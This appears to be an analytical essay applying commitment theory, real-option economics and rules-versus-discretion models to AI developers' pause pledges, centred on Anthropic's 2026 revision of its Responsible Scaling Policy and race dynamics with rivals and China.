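If the cost of breaking the promise rises to 10, pausing costs less, so outsiders expect the developer to pause, and they trust it. The developer never bears the cost of 10. Any cost above 8 would have the same effect, as long as outsiders know about it.

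But the developer may not want to bind itself. If a pause is certain, the developer gains 5 and loses 8, which leaves it 3 worse off than if it had promised nothing. If the chance of a pause is *p*, the developer's expected gain is 5 − 8*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below five-eighths.

| What the developer does | If the pause comes due | If it never does | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
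| Promises nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promises, and a breach would cost 3 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Promises, a breach would cost 10, and outsiders know it | −3 | 5 | 1 |
| Promises, a breach would cost 10, but outsiders think it would cost 3 | −8 | 0 | −4 |

On these numbers, a developer that cannot make its promise believable should not make one. Williams and Freund reached much the same view of Anthropic's rewrite, judging that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow.

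The table also suggests why developers may become less willing to bind themselves as the danger approaches. When a threshold is distant, *p* is small. By early 2026, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build the required protections in that time without a pause or something close to one. That makes *p* large, which gives a company a reason to avoid binding itself even if it doesn't intend to deceive anybody. The public might still gain from a pause that leaves the developer worse off overall, which is an argument for governments to impose promises that companies would not choose.

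A developer can face a large penalty for breaking a promise even if no court enforces it. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because each side values its future dealings with the other. If trust were worth 5 a year to the developer, and a breach would lose it for two years, the developer would lose 10 by breaking its promise. A state's leaders may face a similar penalty, which political scientists call audience costs, if their own public punishes them for backing down. Reputation is a weaker deterrent for a developer that expects its next model to put it so far ahead that it will no longer need anyone's trust.

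### What needs binding and what needs only a goal

Developers may want to bind themselves to gain credibility with outsiders, to resist later temptation, or to influence rivals and regulators. Elster's *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003) similarly distinguishes strategic precommitment, which is aimed at other people, from nonstrategic precommitment.

As the example shows, a developer needs a binding promise to be believed about a costly pause. Without one, it has to earn trust through its actions. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including that it had dropped its unilateral commitments. Amodei replied with a list of actions that included aggressive filtering of biology requests and a delay to the company's Mythos model, but conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi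 agreed that these actions had cost the company a good deal, but thought that other considerations had forced it to act in several cases. A pause triggered by a rule published in advance would be easier to interpret, because outsiders could check the company's action against the rule.

A developer can resist its own temptation without outsiders knowing how, and the method it needs depends on how strong the temptation is. A public goal may be enough to stop managers from putting off dull security work. It probably won't be enough when the developer loses 8 by pausing and only 3 by going ahead. For stronger temptations like this, Schelling suggested handing the decision to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the commitment and who bears none of the other losses. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could be that agent, but under the current policy it usually learns of a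 decision to go ahead only afterwards.

Rivals and regulators sometimes copy a developer's practice even when the developer hasn't bound itself to keep it. Other developers followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, even though Anthropic could always revise its own. According to Williams and Freund, such frameworks have also served as a foundation for regulation. In his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei described how he encourages companies to copy Anthropic. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. As thezvi pointed out, a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered.

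This influence has limits. Karnofsky had the impression from policy discussions that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do, and that nobody had come close to passing a law that required specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. If a developer wants a rival to stop in return for stopping itself, both need promises that will hold. Schelling imagined two people who each agree to send the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to cheat, so neither wants to pay first. They can avoid this by paying in small installments, so that neither risks more than one. Developers could in principle trade short delays in the same way, if they could check on each other.

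### What the policy did inside Anthropic

The best evidence for public goals comes from their use as forcing functions, which make an organization do work it would otherwise put off. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy, has described how this went.

He counts resistance to jailbreaks as a partial success. Researchers gave priority to Anthropic's filters largely because the policy created pressure to withstand jailbreaks. Engineers also had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide on requests for exemptions, and make sure partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and some had their own ideas of what was dangerous. But the company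 had publicly declared the goal, so they knew its leaders wanted it. The Responsible Scaling Officer also met regularly with the departments involved.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like the policy, but he is unsure whether that level was worth all the effort.

Karnofsky is more doubtful about security. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff faster, which he thinks was good. It also focused the company on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even skilled colleagues with authorized access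 from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it set a lower bar, which he thinks the company probably met without the data limits.

The next level of safeguards, which would probably have required holding off state-backed thieves, had even less effect because the goal was too remote to create urgency. Teams could try long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement did not apply soon. Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious but achievable.

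Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for a year and had to defend it, but his account is detailed and admits failures on his own side. It cannot show that a public goal works as well without the threat of a pause, because Anthropic did the jailbreak work while its policy still included that threat. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from everybody knowing that the goal was public and had the leaders' support. He concedes that embarrassment and poor performance reviews are a weaker incentive than having to stop training.

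Anthropic's safety roadmap is a test of goals without that threat. Anthropic reported in April that it had met two of them, but one was to launch some research projects and the other was to write an internal report on data retention. The automated attack system it finished in October is better evidence, because in February Anthropic had called it a research problem and said it was only moderately confident of success. The company chose these goals partly because it thought it could reach them, and it grades the results itself.

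### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Some critics of version 3.0 thought Anthropic had misunderstood the purpose of a commitment. Defenders of the change argued that pausing alone would do little good in the middle of a race. One critic replied that everybody had known this from the beginning, and compared Anthropic to a nuclear power that suffers a first strike and then decides not to retaliate because retaliation would only add to the harm. That decision may be correct once the strike has happened. But the promise to retaliate was meant to prevent the strike, and it could do so only if the attacker believed it would be kept even when retaliation no longer did any good.

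The general point of Schelling's theory of threats is sound, and it applies here. A developer that promises to pause only if pausing seems like a good idea when the time comes earns no extra trust, because it would pause then anyway.

The comparison works less well for rivals. Retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause may help a competitor, and Karnofsky thinks that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat one as an opportunity. To deter them, a developer would have to promise to stop if they stop and threaten to race if they race. Schelling described a game like this, in which a player gets the result he wants only by making a threat and a promise together. Anthropic's old pledge contained no such threat. It also had an escape clause, and the board could rewrite it, so rivals had little reason to treat it as irrevocable. The critic who drew the comparison was not sure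 that even a credible pledge would have prevented the race.

A nuclear power hopes that its threat will deter attack, so that it never has to retaliate. A developer's pledge to pause takes effect when its own models reach the threshold, whether or not the pledge has deterred anyone else. The pledge can still deter the developer's own managers from delay, since they may get the safeguards ready early if they are certain that the alternative is a pause. That could have worked for jailbreak filters, but not for protections that nobody knew how to build in time.

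Schelling also considered what happens after a threat has failed. Both sides then want to undo it, but it is hard to do so without ruining the reputation of the person who made it. Karnofsky chose to revise the policy early and explain why. He feared that if Anthropic waited and invoked its escape clause at the last moment, other developers would learn that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient, though they could have learned the same thing from the early revision.

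## What a binding promise costs

A developer that binds itself loses the chance to act on what it learns afterwards. This is true even of a developer with no temptation to break its promise, and the loss is greatest when the developer knows little at the time it commits. If Anthropic was right in 2024 that models able to copy themselves did not need its stronger safeguards, a binding version of its first policy would have forced it to apply those safeguards to such models anyway.

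### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the value of keeping a choice open, using wild land as their example. A society can develop a wilderness at any time but cannot undo the development, and it may later learn how much the wilderness was worth.

Suppose an owner can develop a valley for a gain of 16. Left wild, the valley will turn out to be worth either 30 or nothing, at even odds, and she will learn which in a year. If she has to decide for good today, she should develop, since the wild valley is worth only 15 on average. If she can wait, half the time she will learn that the valley is worth 30 and keep it, and otherwise she will develop it and get 16. That averages 23, so even if the delay costs her 2, she gets 5 more than by developing today. Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value"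 for the extra value the untouched valley has because she can learn more before deciding. It disappears if she will learn nothing by waiting.

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in a 1994 book, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two ideas relate. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a stock option, which economists call a real option, and gives it up by building. So the firm should build at once only if the factory's expected value exceeds its cost by at least the value of that option.

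A binding promise is also an investment of this kind, because a developer can make one later but cannot easily undo it. *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) models a government that sees each year's economic shock and then decides whether to tie itself permanently to zero inflation. The rule prevents it from softening any shock, while discretion lets it do so but leads the public to expect inflation, which is the time-inconsistency problem again. With the paper's parameter values, a government that had to pick one system forever would pick the rule, whatever the current shock, but one that could still commit the following year kept its discretion in 30.1 percent of cases. Raising the variance of the shocks by a tenth increased that share to about 35 percent.

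This is a reasonable argument for a developer to delay committing but a poor one for never committing, and Haubrich and Ritter do not use it to argue for the latter. The shocks in their example are independent from year to year, so a calm year soon comes and the government commits. The chance that it would still be waiting after five years is about 1 in 400. An AI developer may have its calm years first, so if it waits for a better time to commit, that time may already have passed.

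Option value is also a reason to keep existing promises. When Haubrich and Ritter added a penalty for committing and another for backing out, they found that a government tends to stay with whichever system it has. By the same logic, Anthropic needed a stronger reason to drop its pause pledge in February 2026 than it would have needed not to make one, because people will be slower to believe its next pledge.

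### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer may also be unable to undo a release. Once it publishes a model's weights, or thieves take them, nobody can recall the copies. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw the model but not the advice it has already given. So the argument about the valley can favor a pause. A developer that can release later but cannot undo a release should wait if it expects to learn soon whether its safeguards work.

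Environmental economists study this conflict too. Pollution may do permanent damage, but the money a country spends to prevent it can't be recovered either. The economist Charles Sims writes that the economic irreversibility often has the larger effect, which makes the best policy laxer than it would otherwise be. He then revisits that result for damage that begins at a tipping point that policy can still avoid. Developers describe their capability thresholds as similar tipping points.

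Some of the harm a pause does to the developer may also be permanent. The developer keeps its chips and staff, but it may never win back the months it lost to rivals. Still, a six-week delay is limited, whereas a leak of model weights can't be undone. This difference supports pauses in which the developer expects to learn something, but gives much less support to open-ended pauses from which nobody expects to learn.

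A developer that wants to keep its options open has to choose which ones. If it refuses to bind itself, it can still change its policy, but it might give in to pressure and lose the option of holding the model back, which a binding promise to pause would protect.

### Rules against discretion, with numbers

Economists usually compare rules with discretion in a small model. Let θ (theta) be the action that turns out to be right, measured from the action the policy's drafters thought was right. For a developer, 0 might mean releasing the next model with the schedule and safeguards in the policy. If θ is positive, the developer could safely go further or faster, and if θ is negative, it should hold back more. Nobody knows θ in advance. Its mean is 0, so its variance, σ², is the average of its square.

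Suppose the right action, θ, varies with mean 0 and variance σ², and the loss is the square of the gap between θ and the action taken. A developer with discretion sees θ, but commercial pressure leads it to choose θ + b, so its loss is always b². A fixed rule makes it choose 0 every time, for an average loss of σ². Binding is better when b² exceeds σ². *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes Bengt Holmström's classic version, in which an expert sees the state of the world but always prefers an action b higher than the one preferred by the person who sets the limits.

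Suppose θ is 0 with probability 0.8, and +6 or −6 with probability 0.1 each. Then σ² is 0.2 × 36, or 7.2. If b is 3, the average loss is 9 under discretion and 7.2 under the rule, so the developer should bind itself. But if the surprises were only slightly larger, at +7 and −7, σ² would be 9.8 and discretion would be better.

Now add an escape clause, which lets the developer set the rule aside at a cost to itself of 20. The developer judges by its own wishes, which are always 3 above θ:

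- When θ is 0, it wants 3. Staying at 0 costs it 9 by its own reckoning, so it doesn't pay 20 to escape.
- When θ is +6, it wants 9. Staying at 0 would cost it 81, so it pays.
- When θ is −6, it wants −3. Staying at 0 costs it only 9, so it follows the rule, although the rule is now much too permissive.

The average loss is 0.1 × 9 plus 0.1 × 36, or 4.5, which is half the loss under discretion. If the penalty of 20 is also a loss to society, as when the company destroys useful trust instead of paying a fine into the treasury, the average rises by 2, to 6.5.

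The clause works only if using it costs between 9 and 81. If it costs less than 9, the developer uses it every time and the loss is 9 again, as if there were no rule. A company that can rewrite its own policy at will is in this position. If it costs more than 81, the developer never uses it, and the loss goes back to 7.2.

The fixed rule in this example is stricter than any developer's pledge, because it forbids extra caution too. A promise not to release without safeguards still allows a developer to be more cautious than the promise requires, and Anthropic has always been free to pause when it did not have to. If the rule only forbids going above 0, the developer chooses −3 when θ is −6 and loses 9 instead of 36. This lowers the average loss to 4.5 without an escape clause.

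| Arrangement (b = 3) | Choice when θ = −6 | Choice when θ = 0 | Choice when θ = +6 | Average loss | If the cost of escape is also a social loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | −3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Fixed rule, escape costs 20 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Fixed rule, escape costs 8 | −3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| Upper limit only | −3 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
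| Upper limit, escape costs 20 | −3 | 0 | 9 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The worst figure in the table is in the row where the policy is easy to escape. A company that weakens its policy whenever the policy gets in the way, and loses some useful trust each time, does more harm than one that never had a policy.

### Partial commitment

Economists have proposed several ways to commit without giving up all flexibility. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. But such a banker lets employment swing too much when large shocks hit the economy. Rogoff proved that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight, so society should go only part of the way toward a rigid rule.

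The example shows why. Suppose the developer hands the decision to an officer who feels the same pull but puts an extra weight, w, on staying close to 0. The officer chooses (θ + 3)/(1 + w). The best value of w is b²/σ², or 1.25, which lowers the average loss to 4. The best weight is above zero whenever there is any temptation and finite whenever there are any surprises. But the extra weight also makes the officer react too weakly to bad news, choosing about −1.3 when θ is −6.

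In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed adding an override to Rogoff's banker. The government appoints a conservative banker and leaves him alone in normal times, but it can overrule him at a cost. The threat of being overruled makes him respond to very large shocks. According to *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002), Lohmann proved that this arrangement is better than appointing either an independent banker with society's preferences or a conservative banker who can't be overruled, provided that the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of overruling him.

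Mihov and Sibert find that condition implausible. They also object that nobody can define precisely which circumstances should trigger an override, so an opportunistic government will use it in less than extreme ones. In the example, the cost of 20 solves this problem without a definition, because the developer uses the override only when it badly wants to. But somebody has to make sure that the developer pays.

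Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked which choices a person should rule out beforehand. Their saver knows that she will be tempted to spend too much, but also that she may have a good reason to spend that only she will be able to see. They proved that the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. Any spending beyond what even her greatest real need could justify must come from temptation, so she loses nothing useful when the plan prevents it.

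They also found the exact condition under which she needs only a minimum, with complete freedom above it. The condition concerns how the possible needs are distributed, and almost every distribution meets it when temptation is mild. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be. They applied the result to governments that like to spend, where the equivalent is a cap on spending. For a developer, the equivalent would be a minimum standard of safeguards, with freedom to do more.

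*A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of these results. It showed that "money-burning", a penalty that destroys value instead of passing it to someone else, can be part of the best plan in cases where Amador and colleagues had ruled it out. An escape clause can therefore be worth having even if society shares the loss from using it.

This work suggests that the test of b² against σ² is too crude, since it compares only complete freedom with none. Suppose θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as in Holmström's version. The test would then remove all discretion once b passed about 0.29. With the best upper limit, 1 − b, some discretion is still useful until b reaches 0.5. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) likewise asks how much discretion to allow a central bank that knows more than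 the public about the economy.

### Who measures the temptation

All of this assumes that somebody knows b. Economists can at least calculate the loss from temptation in a model of a central bank. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, finds a large loss from lack of commitment, compared with a policy of targeting inflation. For an AI developer, only a few years of decisions are available to study, and outsiders see only the developer's choice, θ + b, and cannot tell how much of it was θ.

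This is why both sides can take the same event as support for their view. When Anthropic loosened its autonomy threshold, sympathetic readers thought the company had learned something, and suspicious readers thought it wanted fewer obstacles. Amador and colleagues face the same difficulty with savers, since an economist can infer what people needed from their spending only by already knowing how strong their temptation was.

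Developers are in a better position to know θ but a worse one to know b, because people under pressure rarely experience that pressure as bias. A chief executive who sincerely believes that going ahead is right will estimate b at zero, and so will see only disadvantages in a binding promise.

The pull may also change with the stakes. Suppose b is 1 when θ is 0, which happens four times in five, and 7 in the two extreme cases. The loss from discretion depends on the average of b², which is 10.6, so discretion does worse than the rule, whose loss is 7.2. A constant pull equal to the average of b, 2.2, would have favored discretion.

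### When the losses are lopsided

Squaring the errors simplifies the mathematics, but it treats going 6 too far as being as bad as holding back 6 too much. The usual models of monetary policy make a similar simplification. Svensson's *Optimal Policy with Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2010) explains that in the standard framework a central bank needs to consider only its average forecasts, however uncertain they are. That approach would be poorly suited to planning for a small chance of a catastrophe.

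If going too far does ten times as much harm as holding back by the same amount, and the developer's choices stay the same, the average loss rises to 90 under discretion and is 12.6 under the upper limit. Adding the escape clause to the limit now raises the average loss to 18, because a developer that escapes goes 3 too far, which does more harm than holding back by 6.

Now suppose the reverse, that holding back does ten times as much harm, perhaps because a careless rival would take the lead. Discretion again loses 9, the upper limit loses 36.9, and the limit with the escape clause loses only 1.8. So people who agree about b and σ but fear opposite mistakes can still disagree completely about whether a developer should bind itself.

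Extreme surprises that would justify going ahead also matter. Amador and colleagues mention a case in which the saver's possible needs have no upper bound and follow a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common. If the extremes are common enough relative to her temptation, the best plan gives her complete freedom, and otherwise it gives her none. Anthropic's 2023 exception for a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe provided for one such extreme. It is hard to say how likely such cases are, and a developer that wants flexibility has an incentive to emphasize them.

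### When the developer also judges the facts

The escape clause in the example works even though only the developer can see θ, because the developer loses 20 if it escapes, whatever it says about θ. But under a capability policy, the developer itself usually judges whether a model has reached the threshold. A developer that cannot escape the rule may still be able to avoid finding that the threshold has been reached, and if it loses nothing by making a doubtful finding, it can escape without penalty.

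Honest mistakes also weaken the case for discretion. If the developer misjudges θ by a random error with a variance of 4, its average loss under discretion rises from 9 to 13, while the loss under a rule that always requires the same action stays at 7.2. But a trigger is less robust than that rule, because a bad test can set it off needlessly or fail to set it off.

If outsiders could verify θ, developers would not have to choose between commitment and flexibility. Amador and colleagues point out that a person could then avoid all temptation by writing a contract that specified what to do in each case. In the example, the loss would fall to zero. Developers would therefore lose less by binding themselves if outside evaluators had better tests. In November 2026 the tests were not yet precise enough, since METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up was too wide to settle whether the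 company had crossed its threshold.

Outsiders who cannot verify θ might want a veto instead. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a less-informed party does better by letting a better-informed agent decide than by asking the agent for advice, as long as the conflict of interest, b, is not too large relative to that party's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves the less-informed party worse off than letting the agent decide, unless the conflict is extreme. So a board or regulator that demands a veto over releases is implicitly claiming that b is extreme.

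### What each side has to believe

In the example, a developer should prefer discretion to the fixed rule if its b is below about 2.7. The upper limit leaves it free to be more cautious, so it should prefer discretion to the limit only if b is below 2. If it could have the limit together with an escape clause that cost just over b², it should accept the combination whatever its b, even if the cost is a loss to society.

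So a developer that wants full discretion has to believe that its own judgment is sound. It also has to believe either that nobody can set the limit in the right place or attach the right penalty to escaping it, or that the surprises in favor of going ahead will be large and frequent. It could fairly cite its own revisions as evidence that limits are hard to place.

Critics of this resistance have to believe that commercial pressure is strong when a developer decides whether to proceed, and that going too far would do more harm than holding back. They need not think that developers are dishonest or that the thresholds are well placed, because a roughly placed limit can still be better than a decision made under strong enough commercial pressure.

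Good behavior so far should not change the critic's mind very much. In Mihov and Sibert's model, some central bankers always vote for zero inflation, while others would like to inflate but may hide it early in their terms to build a reputation. Hiding it is most attractive when shocks are small. When a large shock comes, the reputation is less likely to be worth the sacrifice, so a banker who has voted strictly through several quiet years may still vote to inflate. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 was a real sacrifice and counts for something, but it does not settle whether the company would hold back for a year with a rival about to pass it.

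## The argument that rivals would not stop

Anthropic attributed its February 2026 rewrite mainly to the behavior of other companies. If one developer stops training or release while its rivals continue (a unilateral pause), the world might end up in more danger than if nobody had stopped. A developer that believes this has a reason not to bind itself even without commercial temptation, because it thinks keeping the promise could do harm.

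The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The total risk from AI depends on what all the developers do, so one company's caution cannot keep it low.
- If one developer stops, its rivals will go on.
- The developer that stops will lose its influence over the others and its ability to do useful safety research.
- Therefore stopping alone makes the world less safe.

Anthropic argued in the introduction to version 3.0 of its policy that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do safety research or advance the public benefit. The company called this a collective action problem. It said the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

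Amodei made the argument in three essays in 2026, and it became less sweeping as the year went on. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes a later passage in which he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September he wanted to slow it, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed "pacing", which meant giving safety work time to keep up without halting training.

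He still set a limit, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*: if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party). In November he again called a pause infeasible and undesirable. But his limit leaves room for any slowdown shorter than that lead.

### When stopping alone would help

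Suppose a careful developer adds 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe over the next few years and its rivals add 6. If, for simplicity, these risks add up, the total is 8 points. If the careful developer stops and its rivals carry on exactly as before, the total falls to 6. For the argument to hold, the rivals would have to become more dangerous once the careful developer stopped.

Suppose the total risk is 8 points if a careful developer continues. Stopping reduces that risk if its rivals would add 7 points without it, but increases it if they would add 9. Continuing makes the world safer only if the developer's presence lowers the risk from its rivals by more than the risk it adds itself.

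In making the case for Anthropic, Amodei wrote in November that a company could "reduce the overall risk from AI" below what it would be without the company, by publishing safety methods that others adopt, making responsible practices attractive to recruits and informing the public about the dangers. He also conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

These two effects work against each other. Suppose the careful developer's own work adds 2 points of risk. Its rivals copy enough from it to lower their risk by 3 points, but they also hurry to keep up with it, which raises their risk by 2. Its presence then lowers their risk by only 1 point, less than the 2 its own work adds, so it should stop. If the rivals would hurry just as much without it, its presence lowers their risk by 3 points, and it should continue. People who agree that Anthropic is careful and that others imitate it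 can still disagree about whether it should stop, depending on how much of its rivals' haste they think is a response to Anthropic. Nobody has measured this, and the developer making the estimate would lose money by stopping.

The argument that rivals would not stop is stronger for misuse than for accidents. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so if a rival has already released one, a second that is no more capable adds little risk. But every developer that trains dangerous models adds its own chance of an accident. If two developers each have an independent 3 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 5.9 percent. If either one stops, the chance falls to 3 percent, even if the other continues. A rival's carelessness is therefore a better excuse for loose filters than for dangerous training. Amodei called for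 a slower pace largely because he feared losing control.

### How long a lead lasts

A developer that is ahead can pause for a while without falling behind. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and that Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind them. Other estimates are at or near the lower end of that range. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about level with American models from six and a half months earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the gap may widen to nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.

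A six-month pause by Anthropic alone would probably let another American company take the lead, and that company would have its own safety framework and be subject to the same laws. A Chinese developer could take the lead only if all the leading American companies slowed down. Competition from China is therefore a serious argument against a long slowdown by the whole American industry, but a much weaker one against a pause by a single company.

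It is also hard to use the lead over China to slow down. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Amodei wanted democracies to make their lead as large as possible so that they would have room to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without a figure, people can cite the same lead to argue that there is room to slow down or that slowing down would be reckless.

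The gap might not close as fast as the argument supposes, because Chinese developers depend partly on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* draws on estimates by IFP, a Washington think tank. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs make up about half of that lead by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's output. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese labs would have six months' less progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

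Restricting computing power might also set American labs back less than it seems. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to their lead, a sixteenfold advantage is four doublings worth about three and a quarter months each. Labs that gave up half of their computing power would then lose only about three months of their lead.

This is encouraging for a slowdown by the whole industry but less so for one by a single company, since Chinese labs could copy whichever American company was still releasing models. Anthropic says its latest defenses against distillation may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If those defenses last, Chinese labs will fall further behind, but an American slowdown will also slow them less.

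The harm from losing the lead is also uncertain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated", because nobody specifies which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last or how it would turn into military power. He argues that an overwhelming American lead could also be dangerous if Chinese leaders acted before it became permanent. Amodei's case rests on the fears that Chinese developers would take risks that American ones avoid, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they succeeded. Someone who doubts both would put the rivals' risk much closer to 7 than to 9.

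### What the developer that stops would lose

Amodei's evidence for Anthropic's influence concerns practices that attract recruits and customers. In September Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees, who would check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon said they supported Amodei's plan, and that OpenAI said it would admit evaluators too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

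A company that admits evaluators loses few sales, but one that pauses may lose customers to its rivals. A rival that also paused would give up its chance to overtake the company, whereas it could admit evaluators and still try to win the race.

Karnofsky expects a lone pause to persuade nobody in the present political climate. He thinks there may be a long period in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. A company that stopped then would look deluded, and its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and hire. He also points out that a proposal for a general stop carries most weight when it comes from the leading developer, so one that stops early and falls behind may no longer be able to lead others to stop.

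That argument is about timing, and it has the same gap as the argument about China, since nobody has said when the leader should make the offer. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might be right one day, even as a way of raising the alarm. But he objects to promising one because he doubts he could define the right circumstances in advance.

Governments reacted less warmly to the September essay than companies did. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's commerce ministry denounced the essay. But Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The ministry's answer is therefore little evidence of how China would respond to an American pause without those demands.

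The claim about safety research is plausible for a long pause but probably false for a short one. Amodei said that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI on the models then available was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger. A developer that stops training keeps its existing models, so it could do more safety research for some months. Anthropic moved staff into such work around the time of its own delay. After a few years, though, a paused developer's models would be out of date, and it might no longer earn enough to pay the researchers.

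### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. In the January essay, as thezvi quotes it, Amodei worried that companies might face such a dilemma over the filters that block help with biological weapons, since each could cut its costs by removing them. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that the incentive to break a worldwide limit on the pace of AI could be enormous. He thinks an agreement would need strong verification, or would have to be so narrow that cheating could not give anyone a decisive military advantage.

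Karnofsky argues that today's race is not a prisoner's dilemma because some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same. To support his conclusion, he needs the stronger claim that these companies would rather have everyone race than have everyone stop, perhaps because they see little danger or expect to win.

The kind of promise that could work depends on the kind of rival. The table scores each outcome for three kinds of rival, from 4 (the rival's favorite) down to 1 (its least favorite).

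| Kind of rival | Both pause | Both race | Rival races alone | Rival pauses alone | If you pause regardless | If you will pause only if the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in a prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | It races | It pauses |
| Prefers the race | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | It races | It races |
| Only wants reassurance | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | It pauses | It pauses |

An unconditional pause persuades a rival to stop only if the rival wants reassurance. A promise to pause if the rival does also works in a prisoner's dilemma, provided the rival believes it and each side can see what the other is doing. Neither will stop a rival that prefers to race, so someone else would have to persuade or compel it.

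Rivals probably differ in their willingness to stop. The executives who endorsed pacing in September sounded willing to accept a joint slowdown, though saying so required little of them. Karnofsky did not name the companies he had in mind. If even one strong developer prefers to race, promises among the others won't reduce the total risk very much, and the argument against stopping alone becomes stronger. A developer that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces loses little by making a promise that binds it only if its rivals stop too.

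### When every developer makes the same argument

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer adds to the risk others' systems already pose. In 2023 Anthropic refused to excuse its own models by pointing to other companies' models. Since February 2026 it has allowed itself that defense, with conditions, but every developer can use the same defense at once.

Suppose four developers each add 2 points of risk, for a total of 8. Each predicts that if it stopped, the other three would take over its customers, speed up and add 9 points between them instead of 6. Each may be right, so all four continue and the total stays at 8. If all four stopped, it would fall close to zero, but each developer takes the others' behavior as given, so none of their calculations includes a joint stop.

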